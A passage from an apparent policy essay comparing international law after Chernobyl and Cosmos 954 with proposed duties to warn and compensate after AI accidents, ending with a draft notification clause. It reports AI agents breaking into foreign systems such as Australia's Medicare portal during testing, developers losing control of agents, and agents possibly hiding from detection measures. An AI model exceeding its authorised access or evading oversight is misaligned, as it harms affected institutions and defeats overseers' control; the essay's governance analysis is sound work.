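Western governments badly wanted to know what had gone wrong, because the Soviet Union was still running reactors of the same type. At first they learned very little. One of Thatcher's advisers noted a "poor Soviet performance on their obligations" in early May, and the Soviet ambassador rejected criticism from the G7, the group of large industrial democracies.

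The Soviet attitude then changed quickly. When Moscow gave western ambassadors new information, British diplomats there called it a "small step" towards "more sensible and civilised behaviour", in a telegram catalogued by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. After Soviet experts explained the accident at an IAEA review meeting in Vienna, British officials praised their "serious and well-prepared presentations" in another telegram. Gorbachev called for a treaty on early warning, and governments were soon negotiating one. In October, when a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear weapons sank near Bermuda, Moscow told Washington immediately.

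A large claim could have endangered this by giving Soviet lawyers a reason to vet every technical report for admissions, and the August explanation to the IAEA was full of them. Sweden's later conduct also fits this account. Chernobyl had harmed Sweden, but Löfstedt and Jankauskas describe how, after the Soviet Union fell, Swedish taxpayers helped pay to make the Soviet-built plant at Ignalina in Lithuania safer.

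This evidence is still circumstantial. No published document in the British file's index shows ministers giving up a claim in exchange for cooperation, and Britain kept its reservation for years while relations improved. The 1996 answer did not mention cooperation, though governments do not always give parliament their most sensitive reasons.

The best-supported explanation is the one Britain gave, that the Soviet Union would not pay and nobody could make it. The lack of an applicable treaty and of a court that could hear a claim is part of this explanation. States' wish for Soviet cooperation accounts fairly well for why none even asked for payment through diplomatic channels, because a claim with almost no chance of payment would still have damaged goodwill somewhat. Doubts about the standard of care and about precautionary bans would have affected the size of an award more than the decision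 to seek one. After 1991, a claim faced a further obstacle because the Soviet Union no longer existed and Ukraine, which now had the plant, was among the chief victims.

### What does the silence prove?

*Transboundary Damage in International Law* (Xue 2003) finds that state practice after Chernobyl did not support the claim that states are strictly liable for all transboundary damage. That is a fair conclusion about strict liability, since governments had a clear opportunity to say so if they believed the Soviet Union owed them compensation simply because its reactor had harmed them.

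The absence of claims after Chernobyl is weak evidence that a careless state owes nothing. A government that does not claim because it expects no payment may still believe it is owed compensation. Britain explicitly said that it might have a claim. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state loses a claim if it waives it or acquiesces in its lapse. A formal reservation is a good defence against the argument that a state has done either, although it becomes less convincing as the years pass.

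The Soviet reply also gives sceptics less support than it first appears to. In the reports that Malone cites, Soviet officials disputed the cause of the agricultural losses but did not argue that a state is free to contaminate its neighbours.

States did speak out about the duty to warn. The US Secretary of State, George Shultz, spoke of "an inherent obligation" to inform other countries, the European Community protested, and the G7 called for a treaty. Although Malone regarded the existing duty as mainly moral, the reaction to Chernobyl supports a duty to warn far more strongly than a duty to pay compensation.

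### Would states stay silent after an AI accident?

Most of the conditions that protected the Soviet Union also protect the states developing frontier AI today. No treaty requires a state to pay for AI accidents, and neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction. The standard of care is clearer than it was in 1986, largely because of the ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change, but how far that standard applies to software is uncertain.

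A state harmed by an AI agent would be worse off than Sweden was in 1986 in two ways. A private company would usually have run the agent, so the injured state would have to prove that the other state had failed to supervise the company, which Sweden would not have needed to do. The injured state may also not know whom to blame. Sweden learned from radiation detectors within about two days that something had happened abroad, whereas Australia learned of the Medicare breach only when OpenAI told it.

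The argument about overreaction would return after an AI accident. Suppose an agent disables one hospital group in state B, at a cost of $5 million, and B's health ministry then disconnects every other hospital from the internet for a week, at a cost of $40 million. State A would offer to discuss the $5 million and call the rest B's own decision. B could answer, as Malone did for the farmers, that any sensible government would have done the same until it knew what the agent was. That answer would be strong for the first day or two, but weaker for the rest of the week if A had promptly sent the agent's logs and B could see from them that the other hospitals were safe.

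A forgoing state has less reason than Britain had to fear the precedent, because it has no frontier developers. Austria's example suggests that this will not be enough to make it claim compensation. The forgoing state may need cooperation more than Europe did in 1986, since it may depend on the frontier state for chips and AI services as well as for information about the accident. That dependence would make it very awkward to press a claim.

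Victims can instead sue OpenAI in California's courts, whereas a German gardener seeking compensation in 1987 faced a state operator that could plead immunity. This makes compensation more likely, but it also makes it easier for governments to avoid making claims against each other, as Australia and the United States have publicly done so far.

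## Why do states resist liability for harm from private activities?

In 1981, the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over Canadian territory. The satellite did far less damage than the Chernobyl reactor did five years later, but a treaty made the launching state liable for the damage it caused. Governments have discussed liability for other dangerous activities for half a century. They generally agree that victims of cross-border accidents should be compensated, but few have been willing to promise to pay them from public funds.

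### Fifty years of promised law

In Principle 22 of the Stockholm Declaration of 1972, states promised to "develop further the international law regarding liability and compensation" for victims of pollution beyond their borders. The declaration did not settle who would pay, and neither did the Rio Declaration, which repeated the promise in Principle 13 twenty years later. The Rio Declaration added that states should do this "in an expeditious and more determined manner", which suggests that little had happened since 1972.

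The International Law Commission (ILC) took up liability for lawful activities in 1978, and its proposal for strict state liability met strong opposition. A later draft still allowed for compensation for harm from lawful activities, so that the victim would not bear the entire loss. In 1997 the ILC split the subject in two, working on prevention first and putting off any decision about compensation. Pemmaraju records that most governments, including Brazil, China, Italy and Mexico, wanted the work on compensation to continue, while the Czech Republic, Japan and the United Kingdom wanted to drop it. A forgoing state could remind China of its position, although China had no frontier AI companies to protect in 1997.

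The ILC finished its articles on prevention in 2001 and its non-binding principles on compensation in 2006. The preamble to the principles, in the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006), acknowledges that accidents may happen even if the state has met all its duties of prevention. The UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022) commended the principles to governments "once again" and postponed the question of a treaty to the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in 2027.

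In that year's debate in the Assembly's legal committee, small island states wanted stronger liability rules than the United States did. Bigge (2022), in *U.S. Remarks at a Meeting of the Sixth Committee*, said the United States strongly supported keeping the texts as they were and did not see them as the basis for a global treaty. On the same day, Challenger (2022), in *AOSIS Sixth Committee Statement on Transboundary Harm*, spoke for 39 small island states that expect to be victims of rising seas and plastic waste. Challenger maintained that customary law already includes a duty to compensate for transboundary harm. That is correct when a state has broken an obligation, but applying the duty to states that were careful goes further than the ILC did, because the ILC deliberately left open which of its principles were already custom.

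### How the 2006 Principles would work

The Principles apply to the same activities as the prevention articles, so it is equally uncertain whether they cover software. They deal with the case in which state A has supervised its companies properly and an accident harms state B anyway. The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) makes clear that A itself need not pay. A should instead make sure that money is available, in four steps:

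1. A makes the operator of the activity liable without proof of fault.
2. A requires the operator to carry insurance or some other financial guarantee.
3. Where appropriate, A requires the industry to set up a common fund.
4. If all this is not enough, A ensures that "additional financial resources are made available".

Suppose an AI agent from state A causes $300 million of damage in state B. A's law caps the company's liability at $100 million, which its insurer pays, and an industry fund pays another $120 million. Under the fourth step, A should ensure that someone provides the remaining $80 million. But the wording is only "should", and according to the commentary, A does not have to set up a government fund, and compensation can be "adequate" without being full, provided that it is not arbitrary or grossly disproportionate to the damage. A could probably stop at $220 million and claim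 to have followed the Principles.

The International Law Commission considers it unjust to make victims prove negligence in a complex technology whose risks the industry "closely guards as a secret", and this reasoning fits AI well. B would still have to prove causation, which the Commission's commentary calls a highly discretionary and unpredictable branch of law. Schemes that don't require proof of fault commonly cap what the operator must pay, as a fair exchange, but the commentary warns that a cap set too low could become a "licence to pollute".

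The operator is whoever is in command or control of the activity at the time of the accident. A parent company or even a government could be the operator, but an employee could not. For an AI agent working for a customer, the operator could be the customer or the developer. According to the commentary, the aim is to make the party liable that had the most effective control of the risk or is able to pay. This points to the developer if it can monitor the agent and shut it down. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it alone, this points to that person, who may be unable to pay.

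### The exception for space

The International Law Commission found that states had themselves accepted liability in "essentially" one field, outer space. Under Article II of the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the surface of the earth. The victim need not prove fault, and the convention sets no cap on compensation. A launching state is one that launches an object, pays for the launch, or has its territory or facility used for the launch. A government is therefore liable for a private company's rocket. If an object has two launching states, the victim can claim the full sum from either.

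The Soviet Union put Cosmos 954, the satellite that fell on Canada, into orbit in September 1977 with a uranium-fuelled reactor on board. It re-entered the atmosphere on 24 January 1978 and scattered debris over the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. In its statement of claim, Canada complained that Moscow had not warned it (*Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1981, in the Japanese space agency's collection of space law). On the day of the crash, the Soviet ambassador said that parts might fall near the Aleutian Islands, that any pollution would be insignificant, and that Soviet specialists could come and help. Canada instead wanted answers about the reactor, and received the most useful ones four months later.

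Canadian soldiers and nuclear officials searched until October. All but two of the fragments they recovered were radioactive, and some were dangerous enough to kill. The money worked out as follows:

| | Canadian dollars |
|---|---:|
| Cost of the search and clean-up | 13,970,143.66 |
| Canada's claim | 6,041,174.70 |
| Soviet payment | 3,000,000.00 |

Canada thus received just under half of what it claimed and about 21% of what it spent. The claim was modest because, as *After the Fall* explains, Canada left out staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway, and it did not ask for interest. Canada made its claim in March 1979. The two governments held three rounds of talks in 1980 and signed a settlement on 2 April 1981.

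The Soviet Union did not admit liability. The settlement describes the payment as final for "all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite and does not mention the convention. Canada had also argued that the intrusion violated its sovereignty and that absolute liability for very dangerous activities had become a general principle of law. The settlement supports neither argument, so it would be of little use to a state with a claim unrelated to space.

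In practice, Canada did much better than Europe did after Chernobyl. It did not have to show that Soviet engineers had been careless. If the talks had failed, Canada could have demanded a claims commission under the convention, though the commission's decision would have been binding only if both states had agreed to that. If the Soviet Union had refused to pay anything, it would have been openly disregarding a treaty it had joined.

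One reason states accepted liability for satellites but refused it for factories is that governments themselves carried out almost every launch in 1972, so a state was mostly promising to pay for its own mistakes. Debris can also fall on almost any country, including the other space powers. Launches were few, and serious damage on the ground was unlikely. It is also usually easy to establish where a satellite came from, as with Cosmos 954, where one fragment had Cyrillic letters on it.

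State responsibility for private space activity was also a compromise. During negotiations on the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to let companies operate there. The treaty allowed private activity on condition that states took responsibility for it. When private launch companies became important decades later, their governments were already liable for them. AI companies, by contrast, became large and influential before any government had agreed to take responsibility for their accidents.

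### Treaties that never took effect

If governments were only protecting their treasuries, they should have welcomed treaties that made companies pay. They negotiated several and then failed to ratify them. Three of these have never entered into force:

| Treaty | Harm covered | Limit on liability | Ratifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugano Convention (1993) | Dangerous activities that damage people, property or the environment | None | None, of 3 needed |
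| Basel Protocol (1999) | Hazardous waste moved between countries | Yes | About a dozen, of 20 needed |
| Kyiv Protocol (2003) | Industrial accidents that pollute shared waters | Yes | 1, of 16 needed |

All three treaties would have made companies liable without proof of fault. The lack of a cap on liability may have put governments off the Lugano Convention, but it cannot account for their reluctance over the other two. More than twenty governments signed the Kyiv Protocol, but only Hungary ratified it. Hungary had been downstream of a spill in January 2000, when cyanide from a gold mine in Romania flowed down the Tisza into the country and killed enormous numbers of fish.

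Treaties of this kind can succeed, as the conventions on oil spills show. The shipowner pays first, up to a limit, and a fund financed by companies that receive oil pays more. The damage is highly visible, insurers know the business, and the cost falls on a worldwide industry rather than on one country's manufacturers. The three failed treaties, by contrast, covered a wide range of ordinary industry at home. In 2004 the European Union instead chose a directive for its own members, which makes companies pay for preventing and repairing environmental damage but gives people no claim for injury or lost property.

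### Climate change and COVID-19

Climate change, a much larger harm, made governments even more cautious about liability. In Article 8 of the 2015 Paris Agreement, states recognised that climate change causes loss and damage. But in the decision adopting the agreement, they added that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". The United States had pressed for that sentence. Some Pacific island states, including Nauru and Tuvalu, accepted the agreement but declared that they were not giving up any rights under general international law.

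The sentence limits only claims based on Article 8. According to *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* (2025), large emitters went further and argued in court that the climate treaties had displaced any general rules on transboundary harm. The ICJ rejected that argument in its 2025 opinion. An assurance on AI could contain a similar sentence, and a forgoing state would need to check that the sentence did not also exclude claims under the no-harm principle.

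COVID-19 led to many demands but almost no claims between states. In 2021 Donald Trump, who was then out of office, called for China to pay $10 trillion. Miller, who makes a more sober legal case, does not try to prove that a regulatory failure in China caused the pandemic, and would reduce any remedy to account for how much other countries had worsened their own losses.

*International Liability for Harm*, a May 2020 Legal Planet post, treats failure to warn as the most plausible basis for a claim against China over COVID-19. It identifies causation as a major obstacle, because a claimant would have to prove that an earlier warning would have stopped the disease or limited its spread. The post also questions whether anyone could collect damages from a superpower. A government that raised the subject could also face trade retaliation. Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020,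 without asking for compensation, and within weeks China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley, though it said the two were unrelated.

The US state of Missouri has come closest to holding China liable over the pandemic. It sued in an American court in 2020, and the courts dismissed most of the case because of China's sovereign immunity. They allowed one claim, that China had hoarded protective equipment, and in March 2025 a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion. China did not take part in the case and refused to accept the judgment. No national government has brought China before an international court over the pandemic.

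### What governments fear

Finance ministries worry about liability because the sums could be very large. If the world's losses from COVID-19 were $10 trillion and a tribunal found Chinese officials to blame for 5% of them, China would owe $500 billion. A company's liability ends in practice when its money runs out, and a treaty can cap it earlier, but a state that accepts uncapped liability has no such limit. Software poses the same problem as a virus, because one fault can affect many countries at once.

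Most industrial states can also expect both to cause harm and to suffer it. Suppose A and B each cause the other about $50 million of harm a year. If both accept liability, each pays and receives $50 million, and both also pay legal fees. It's cheaper for the two governments to forgo claims against each other and help their own citizens. The farmers in each country may disagree, but governments negotiate the treaties. This reasoning fails when the harm goes mostly in one direction, as it does for Hungary and the small islands, and those are the states that have asked for liability.

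States also resist liability to protect industry, a motive that is hard to separate from real public benefit. The International Law Commission started from the view that hazardous activities are often essential to economic development. *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law*, however, argues that big emitters, rich and poor, treated other countries' losses as necessary for profitable growth. It also notes that the same governments have accepted broad duties to compensate foreign investors, sometimes in "crippling" amounts. States will evidently promise to pay foreigners when they expect something in return, in this case investment.

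The most respectable objection is that the polluter should pay. If A's taxpayers cover the damage from a private company's agent, they in effect subsidize the company, which keeps the profits and passes on part of the cost. The International Law Commission treats the polluter-pays principle as essential to its Principles. However, a tribunal held in 2004, in a dispute between France and the Netherlands over pollution of the Rhine, that it is not a general rule of international law. The principle also doesn't settle who should pay when the polluter is bankrupt or unknown. A government that relies on it ought at least to make sure that its companies can pay, and the governments that left the three treaties unratified did not do that for foreign victims.

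### Would liability make governments regulate?

The argument for making the state pay is that only the state can license a company, inspect it and close it down, and a government that must pay for accidents has a financial reason to do these things well. Under the duty of due diligence, a regulator that looks for dangers and finds them creates evidence that A knew of the risk, which gives A a reason not to look. Making A liable whether or not it knew removes that reason.

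Space law offers some evidence for this. Britain's Outer Space Act of 1986 requires companies to obtain a licence and to reimburse the government for any claim it has to pay. American law requires launch companies to carry insurance of up to $500 million against third-party claims. Both governments knew that a foreign victim could claim compensation from them. They might have regulated rockets anyway, as they regulate aircraft, but they would have had less reason to require companies to repay the government.

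A rich state could also pay an occasional claim and change nothing. The treasury would pay, not the officials who failed to inspect, and the department that promotes the industry may have more influence than the one that supervises it. The International Law Commission cautions that, even for companies, the assumption that strict liability improves safety "may not always hold up". Liability is likely to improve safety most if the state pays the victim and then recovers the money from the company, as Britain can for satellites. This also answers much of the objection about the polluter, since the taxpayer loses only what the company cannot repay.

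### A few rich and valuable companies

Frontier AI has few companies, and in that respect it resembles the space industry more than the chemical industry. The United States and China could hardly claim ignorance, as developing countries did after Bhopal, about a handful of developers based on their own territory. They can license each developer and require insurance, as they do for rocket launches.

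The promise is less expensive than it sounds because the companies are wealthy. A large developer could pay for a $5 million hospital outage, and probably for the $300 million accident above, without its government's help. The state's money would matter for a disaster that no company could pay for. Covering the $100 billion grid collapse imagined earlier would cost an average of $10 million a year if its yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, but $1 billion if the chance is 1 in 100. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so a finance ministry would have good reason to insist on a cap. A forgoing state could reply that it already bears the same unknown risk without having chosen it.

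The strategic value of AI is the greatest obstacle to state liability. A government that believes it is in a race will resist any burden its rival does not share, which suggests that neither the United States nor China would accept liability without the other. But the more a government treats its AI companies as national assets, the less convincing it is to call their accidents a private matter. The ILC justified operator liability partly by arguing that whoever seeks the benefit of a risky activity should bear its costs, and a government that relies on frontier AI for military strength and economic growth shares in that benefit.

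Frontier states have little to gain from reciprocal liability, because a state that forgoes developing frontier AI will rarely be the source of a frontier accident. They would need another reason to accept liability. The failed treaties offered upstream states almost nothing in return for taking on new claims, but the proposed bargain could give frontier states a reason, because the other state would give up its own development of the technology. The United States made a similar exchange in the compromise on space, when it accepted responsibility for private companies in order to keep space open to them.

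The terms could also be easier to accept than general liability. A frontier state could promise to pay for accidents caused by the few most capable systems, up to a fixed sum, and state that a payment admits no fault and sets no precedent for other industries. Canada accepted its C$3 million on much the same terms. A forgoing state would get no admission that the other government had been careless, but that is probably an acceptable trade if the money replaces a hospital's servers.

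## Would a duty to warn and assist, on the nuclear model, work for AI?

Warning other states costs a government far less than compensating them, and states agreed on warnings quickly after Chernobyl. On 26 September 1986, five months after the accident, they adopted one treaty on notifying other states of a nuclear accident and another on providing assistance. The notification treaty needed only three states to take effect. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway bound themselves to it on the day it was adopted, and it took effect a month later (United Nations Treaty Series, 1986). Both treaties now have well over 100 parties, including the United States and China.

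Much of the text of the nuclear agreements would suit AI with few changes. The main difficulty is that a reactor's operators usually notice an accident at once, whereas an AI developer may take months to notice one.

### What the notification treaty requires

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". Article 1 covers private operators under a state's jurisdiction or control as well as the state's own plants. A neighbour therefore need not prove that the state ran the plant or supervised it badly.

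The state that has the accident is the first to judge whether these conditions are met. The treaty gives no figure for "radiological safety significance", and it does not let the IAEA decide. A neighbour that disagrees can go to arbitration or the ICJ after a year of failed talks, unless either state opted out of that procedure when it joined, as the United States and China both did.

If the conditions are met, the state must notify the IAEA and the states that may be affected "forthwith", giving the nature, time and place of the accident. It must then promptly provide further details, including the assumed cause, the likely course of the release and the protective measures taken. Article 5 requires only the data "then available", so an unfinished investigation does not justify delay. Under Article 7, every party must name a contact point available at all hours.

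The treaty's duty to report covers accidents involving "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including a submarine's, but not accidents involving nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" report other nuclear accidents, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have said they will voluntarily report those involving weapons.

### Who helps, and who pays

Under the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state that needs help may ask any other party for it, wherever the accident began. The other party must answer promptly but may refuse. Even the state where the accident began has no duty to help.

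The state that asked for help directs the work on its own territory and may also have to pay for it. Under Article 7, the helper may work for free, and in deciding whether to do so it should consider where the accident began and the needs of countries without nuclear facilities. If the helper wants its costs back, the state that asked must reimburse them.

The helping state's staff are also immune from arrest and legal process for what they do on duty. The host state, which asked for help, may not sue over damage the helpers cause while assisting, except for wilful misconduct. States can opt out of these protections. Suppose foreign engineers arrive after a release that caused $50 million of damage and accidentally wreck a $1 million water plant. The host state cannot claim the $1 million, but it keeps any claim it has for the $50 million.

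States have used this treaty mostly for smaller emergencies, such as lost radioactive sources. Several have sent injured people abroad for treatment.

### Fukushima, the ruthenium cloud and Zaporizhzhia

Japan began reporting to the IAEA on 11 March 2011, the day a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and continued to do so. Other governments still thought they were getting too little information, and the IAEA's director general flew to Tokyo within a week to ask for more. Japan had evacuated people within 20 km of the plant, but the United States advised its citizens to stay 80 km away.

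In April, the plant's operator deliberately released about 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea to make room for more radioactive water. Foreign embassies learned of the release at about the time it began, and South Korea complained. Japanese ministers replied that they expected no significant cross-border harm. They may well have been right, but neighbouring states had no chance to check beforehand.

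In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material that does not occur in nature. The IAEA asked its members whether they had had an accident, and none of the dozens that answered said yes. Calculations from wind patterns suggested that the material came from the southern Urals. The Russian weather service confirmed that ruthenium levels near the Mayak nuclear complex had been almost a thousand times higher than the month before, but the Russian nuclear company denied that Mayak was the source. In 2019 a large group of European scientists concluded that Mayak was very probably the source.

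Even so, Russia may not have broken the treaty. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone, so Russia could have argued that the release had no safety significance abroad. The treaty leaves that judgement to the state where the release happened, which has the most reason to stay silent.

Russian troops seized Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, Europe's largest nuclear power station, in March 2022. Ukraine's regulator continued to report on the plant to the IAEA. Ukraine still had the legal duties of the host, but it no longer controlled the plant and could not inspect the reactors freely. The IAEA stationed its own staff there from September 2022, which gave other countries a source of information independent of both sides.

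Independent detection can therefore replace some of the information a silent state withholds. Other countries can learn that something has happened and, with enough monitoring stations, roughly where. That was enough to make Moscow acknowledge Chernobyl in 1986. In 2017, detection produced strong evidence but no admission, and nobody outside Russia learned for certain what had gone wrong.

### AI reports go to the wrong government

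Several laws already require AI developers to report incidents, but only to authorities at home or in the EU. The table applies each deadline to the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, which OpenAI had recorded by 12 August, assuming for now that each rule covered the breach.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Latest date for the Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable public authority | 27 August |
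| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | New York State | 15 August |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | European Commission's AI Office | 17 August |
| What OpenAI did | None | Services Australia | 10 September |

Under each deadline, a report would have been due at least two weeks before OpenAI's email, but Australia would not have received it. California's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government but is not required to, and the Californian law does not require the federal government to pass them to Australia.

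OpenAI probably had nothing to report under California's law. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's use of deception against its developer to escape controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's law largely follows California's definitions.

The EU's rules fit somewhat better. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadlines. Those come from a code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily and can use to show that they comply with the Act. The code counts serious cyber attacks as reportable incidents, but OpenAI could have argued that reading some program files in Australia was not serious and had nothing to do with the EU.

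The AI Act contains one rule closer to the nuclear model. For high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure, the report goes to the member state where the incident happened. A German provider would therefore report an accident in Portugal to the Portuguese authorities. A state outside the EU gets no such report.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would put the duty to report on the victim. Essential services and data centres would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Such a rule would not have helped in June, because Services Australia did not know there was anything to report.

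### Talks between governments

The same announcement describes the Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. One of its four "guardrails" is that governments and the public are told about the risks, with developers "quick to report incidents". That wording does not require one government to warn another, and it sets no deadline. Britain could add both, since the AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Britain has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could become a modest form of assistance.

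The United States and China have gone further, though only with each other. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, they agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes this phrase from both governments' statements. The American statement uses the administration's term for AI, "SI", short for super intelligence.

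In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert. Two days later, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, which is still far from a rule on when one government should warn the other.

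Earlier hotlines give some reason for doubt. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* points out that the existing defence line needs 48 hours' notice for a call. Beijing did not answer Washington's calls after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. Both times, the governments were in a dispute, which is when a hotline matters most.

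Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular meetings with a narrow scope, drawing on an existing agreement between the two countries' armed forces on safety at sea. Officials who already know each other might at least answer each other's calls. The meetings would also give them time to agree beforehand on what a warning means.

The channel would be useful mainly for stopping one nuclear power from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It would not help Australia, Kenya or any other forgoing state unless Washington or Beijing chose to pass a warning on.

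### Which AI accidents should count?

The nuclear trigger depends on a radioactive release, which instruments can measure. AI incidents have no single equivalent quantity. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs to be handled beyond the national level, and proposed a common framework that lets each government choose its response.

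One option is to define the event that triggers a warning by its harm, as California does. This keeps the number of warnings low, but it leaves out nearly everything that happened in 2026 and delays the warning until somebody is hurt. The other option is to define the event by what the AI system did, such as entering a private system without permission. A developer can often see this in its own logs before anyone knows how much damage there is.

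The second test might produce too many warnings, though probably not from incidents during AI testing. The Anthropic model that scanned about 9,000 targets broke into one company's application, so it would have triggered only one warning. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents. Even if all of them had reached foreign systems, a duty officer could have read that many warnings. Agents working for customers are a harder case, because there could soon be millions of them making small mistakes every day. It would be reasonable to require an immediate warning about these agents only when an essential service is at risk, and to report other incidents monthly.

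Incidents that are minor on their own can be serious together. Gomez and Machado (2026) argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the criteria for a response should cover patterns of incidents. If one agent uses the same flaw to enter 50 small clinics in 20 countries, each government sees only a few minor break-ins. The developer can see all 50, so it should have to report the pattern.

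Military systems would need something like Article 3. A government whose intelligence agency loses control of an AI agent will not explain what the agent was for, but it could still tell state B that the agent is in a hospital's network and how to remove it. The hospital needs only that information, and an AI treaty could require the government to share it while letting the government withhold the rest.

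### A warning can make the damage worse

News that a government website has an unrepaired weakness invites others to exploit it, whereas news of a radioactive cloud does not make the cloud more dangerous. In the Medicare case, it seems sensible that the agency confirmed the weakness, on or before 15 September, before the public learned of the breach on 23 September.

The first warning should therefore go privately to the affected state. If the weakness is in software that many countries use, the sender must also warn the software's maker at the same time, so that it can prepare a repair. Article 5(3) of the Notification Convention already lets a state provide information in confidence. An AI clause would need to go further, because a dishonest recipient could use the weakness against a third country before the maker repaired it. No wording can fully prevent this, but the sender can reduce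 the danger by naming the affected system first and giving the technical details only to the people who will repair it.

Developers will also worry about lawsuits. OpenAI's published account of the Hugging Face break-in did not prevent two suits against it, and its lawyers might advise saying less next time. A rule that a warning is not an admission of fault would help in dealings between governments, but it should not keep the underlying logs out of court, since the victim may have no other evidence.

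### What if the developer does not know?

Soviet officials in Moscow learned of the Chernobyl explosion from the plant within hours, but OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare breach. If the duty to warn begins only when a developer knows about an incident, developers have a reason not to look for incidents.

A duty to warn needs to come with a duty to check for incidents. If developers had to check the records of every test within a week, the deadline for a warning could run from the day a proper check would have found the incident. This would not cover open-weight models, because their developers hold no records of what other people's copies do. For those models, the victim or the company renting out the servers would usually find out first, and the state where the servers are would have to send the warning.

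AI also has no good equivalent of a radiation monitor. Investigators could infer what kind of plant had released the ruthenium-106 from the isotope itself, and where the plant was from the wind. An intruding agent leaves traces in the victim's logs, but these may look like the work of any competent hacker. Hugging Face had such traces and did not know for days whose agents had left them.

The closest equivalent to monitoring stations so far has been the two outside researchers who linked the German wiki's intruders to OpenAI. Governments could improve on this by requiring test agents to use registered network addresses, so that a victim could look up who was behind a connection. They could also set up decoy servers to attract stray agents. An agent trying to hide might avoid both, so these measures would catch careless accidents better than determined escapes.

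The Notification Convention offers a precedent for helping exposed states do their own monitoring. Article 8 lets a state with no nuclear activities ask the IAEA to study a radiation monitoring system if its neighbour has a nuclear programme but has not joined the treaty. A forgoing state could ask for similar help monitoring its hospitals and ministries, whether or not its neighbours have joined a treaty.

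### Help that only one party can give

After a nuclear accident, many countries can supply doctors, pumps and measuring equipment, so it matters less if one of them refuses. After an AI accident, the developer may be the only one able to stop the agent, cancel its access or explain its logs. An accident assurance that copied the right to refuse from the Assistance Convention would therefore have a serious defect. The frontier state should have to get the developer to do these things at no cost to the victim, who did not cause the accident.

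For other kinds of help, the nuclear rules seem about right. State B should direct the work in its own hospitals, and it may prefer that A's engineers advise from a distance, because they would otherwise see patients' records. If A's engineers erase a server by mistake, A should have the usual protection, as long as they acted in good faith and B keeps its claim for the original outage.

### A minimal clause

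A short notification clause could look like this:

1. This clause applies if an AI system that a company or public body under a party's jurisdiction built or runs enters a private computer system in another state without permission or disrupts a service there, or is likely to do either.
2. The party must ensure that it hears of this within 24 hours of the company or body having good reason to suspect it. The party must then warn the affected state's contact point within another 24 hours. If it does not know which state is affected, it must warn all parties.
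3. The first warning gives the facts available: the system affected, the time, what the AI system did, whether it has stopped and whom to call. Missing facts do not justify delay.
4. Each party must require its frontier developers to check the records of every test and training run within seven days. The 24 hours in point 2 start no later than the day when a proper check would have found the incident.
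5. A state that suspects an incident may question any party, which must ask its developers and answer within seven days.
6. The receiving state may use details of a weakness only to protect computer systems. A warning is not an admission of fault.

The fifth point fills a gap in the nuclear treaty, which entitles an affected state to further information only from a state that has already provided some. States could use existing contact points. Since 2024 the United Nations has kept a directory of government contacts for serious cyber incidents, and more than 100 states have joined it.

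### Testing it on Australia and the German wiki

If the clause had bound the United States and Australia in June 2026, the fourth point would have applied to the Medicare breach of 19 June, because OpenAI described the breach as part of internal training and evaluation. A proper check would have found it by 26 June. The US government would have heard by 27 June and Australia by 28 June, 75 days before Services Australia's staff learned of it on 11 September. Without the duty to check records, the deadline would have been about 14 August, which would have saved only four weeks.

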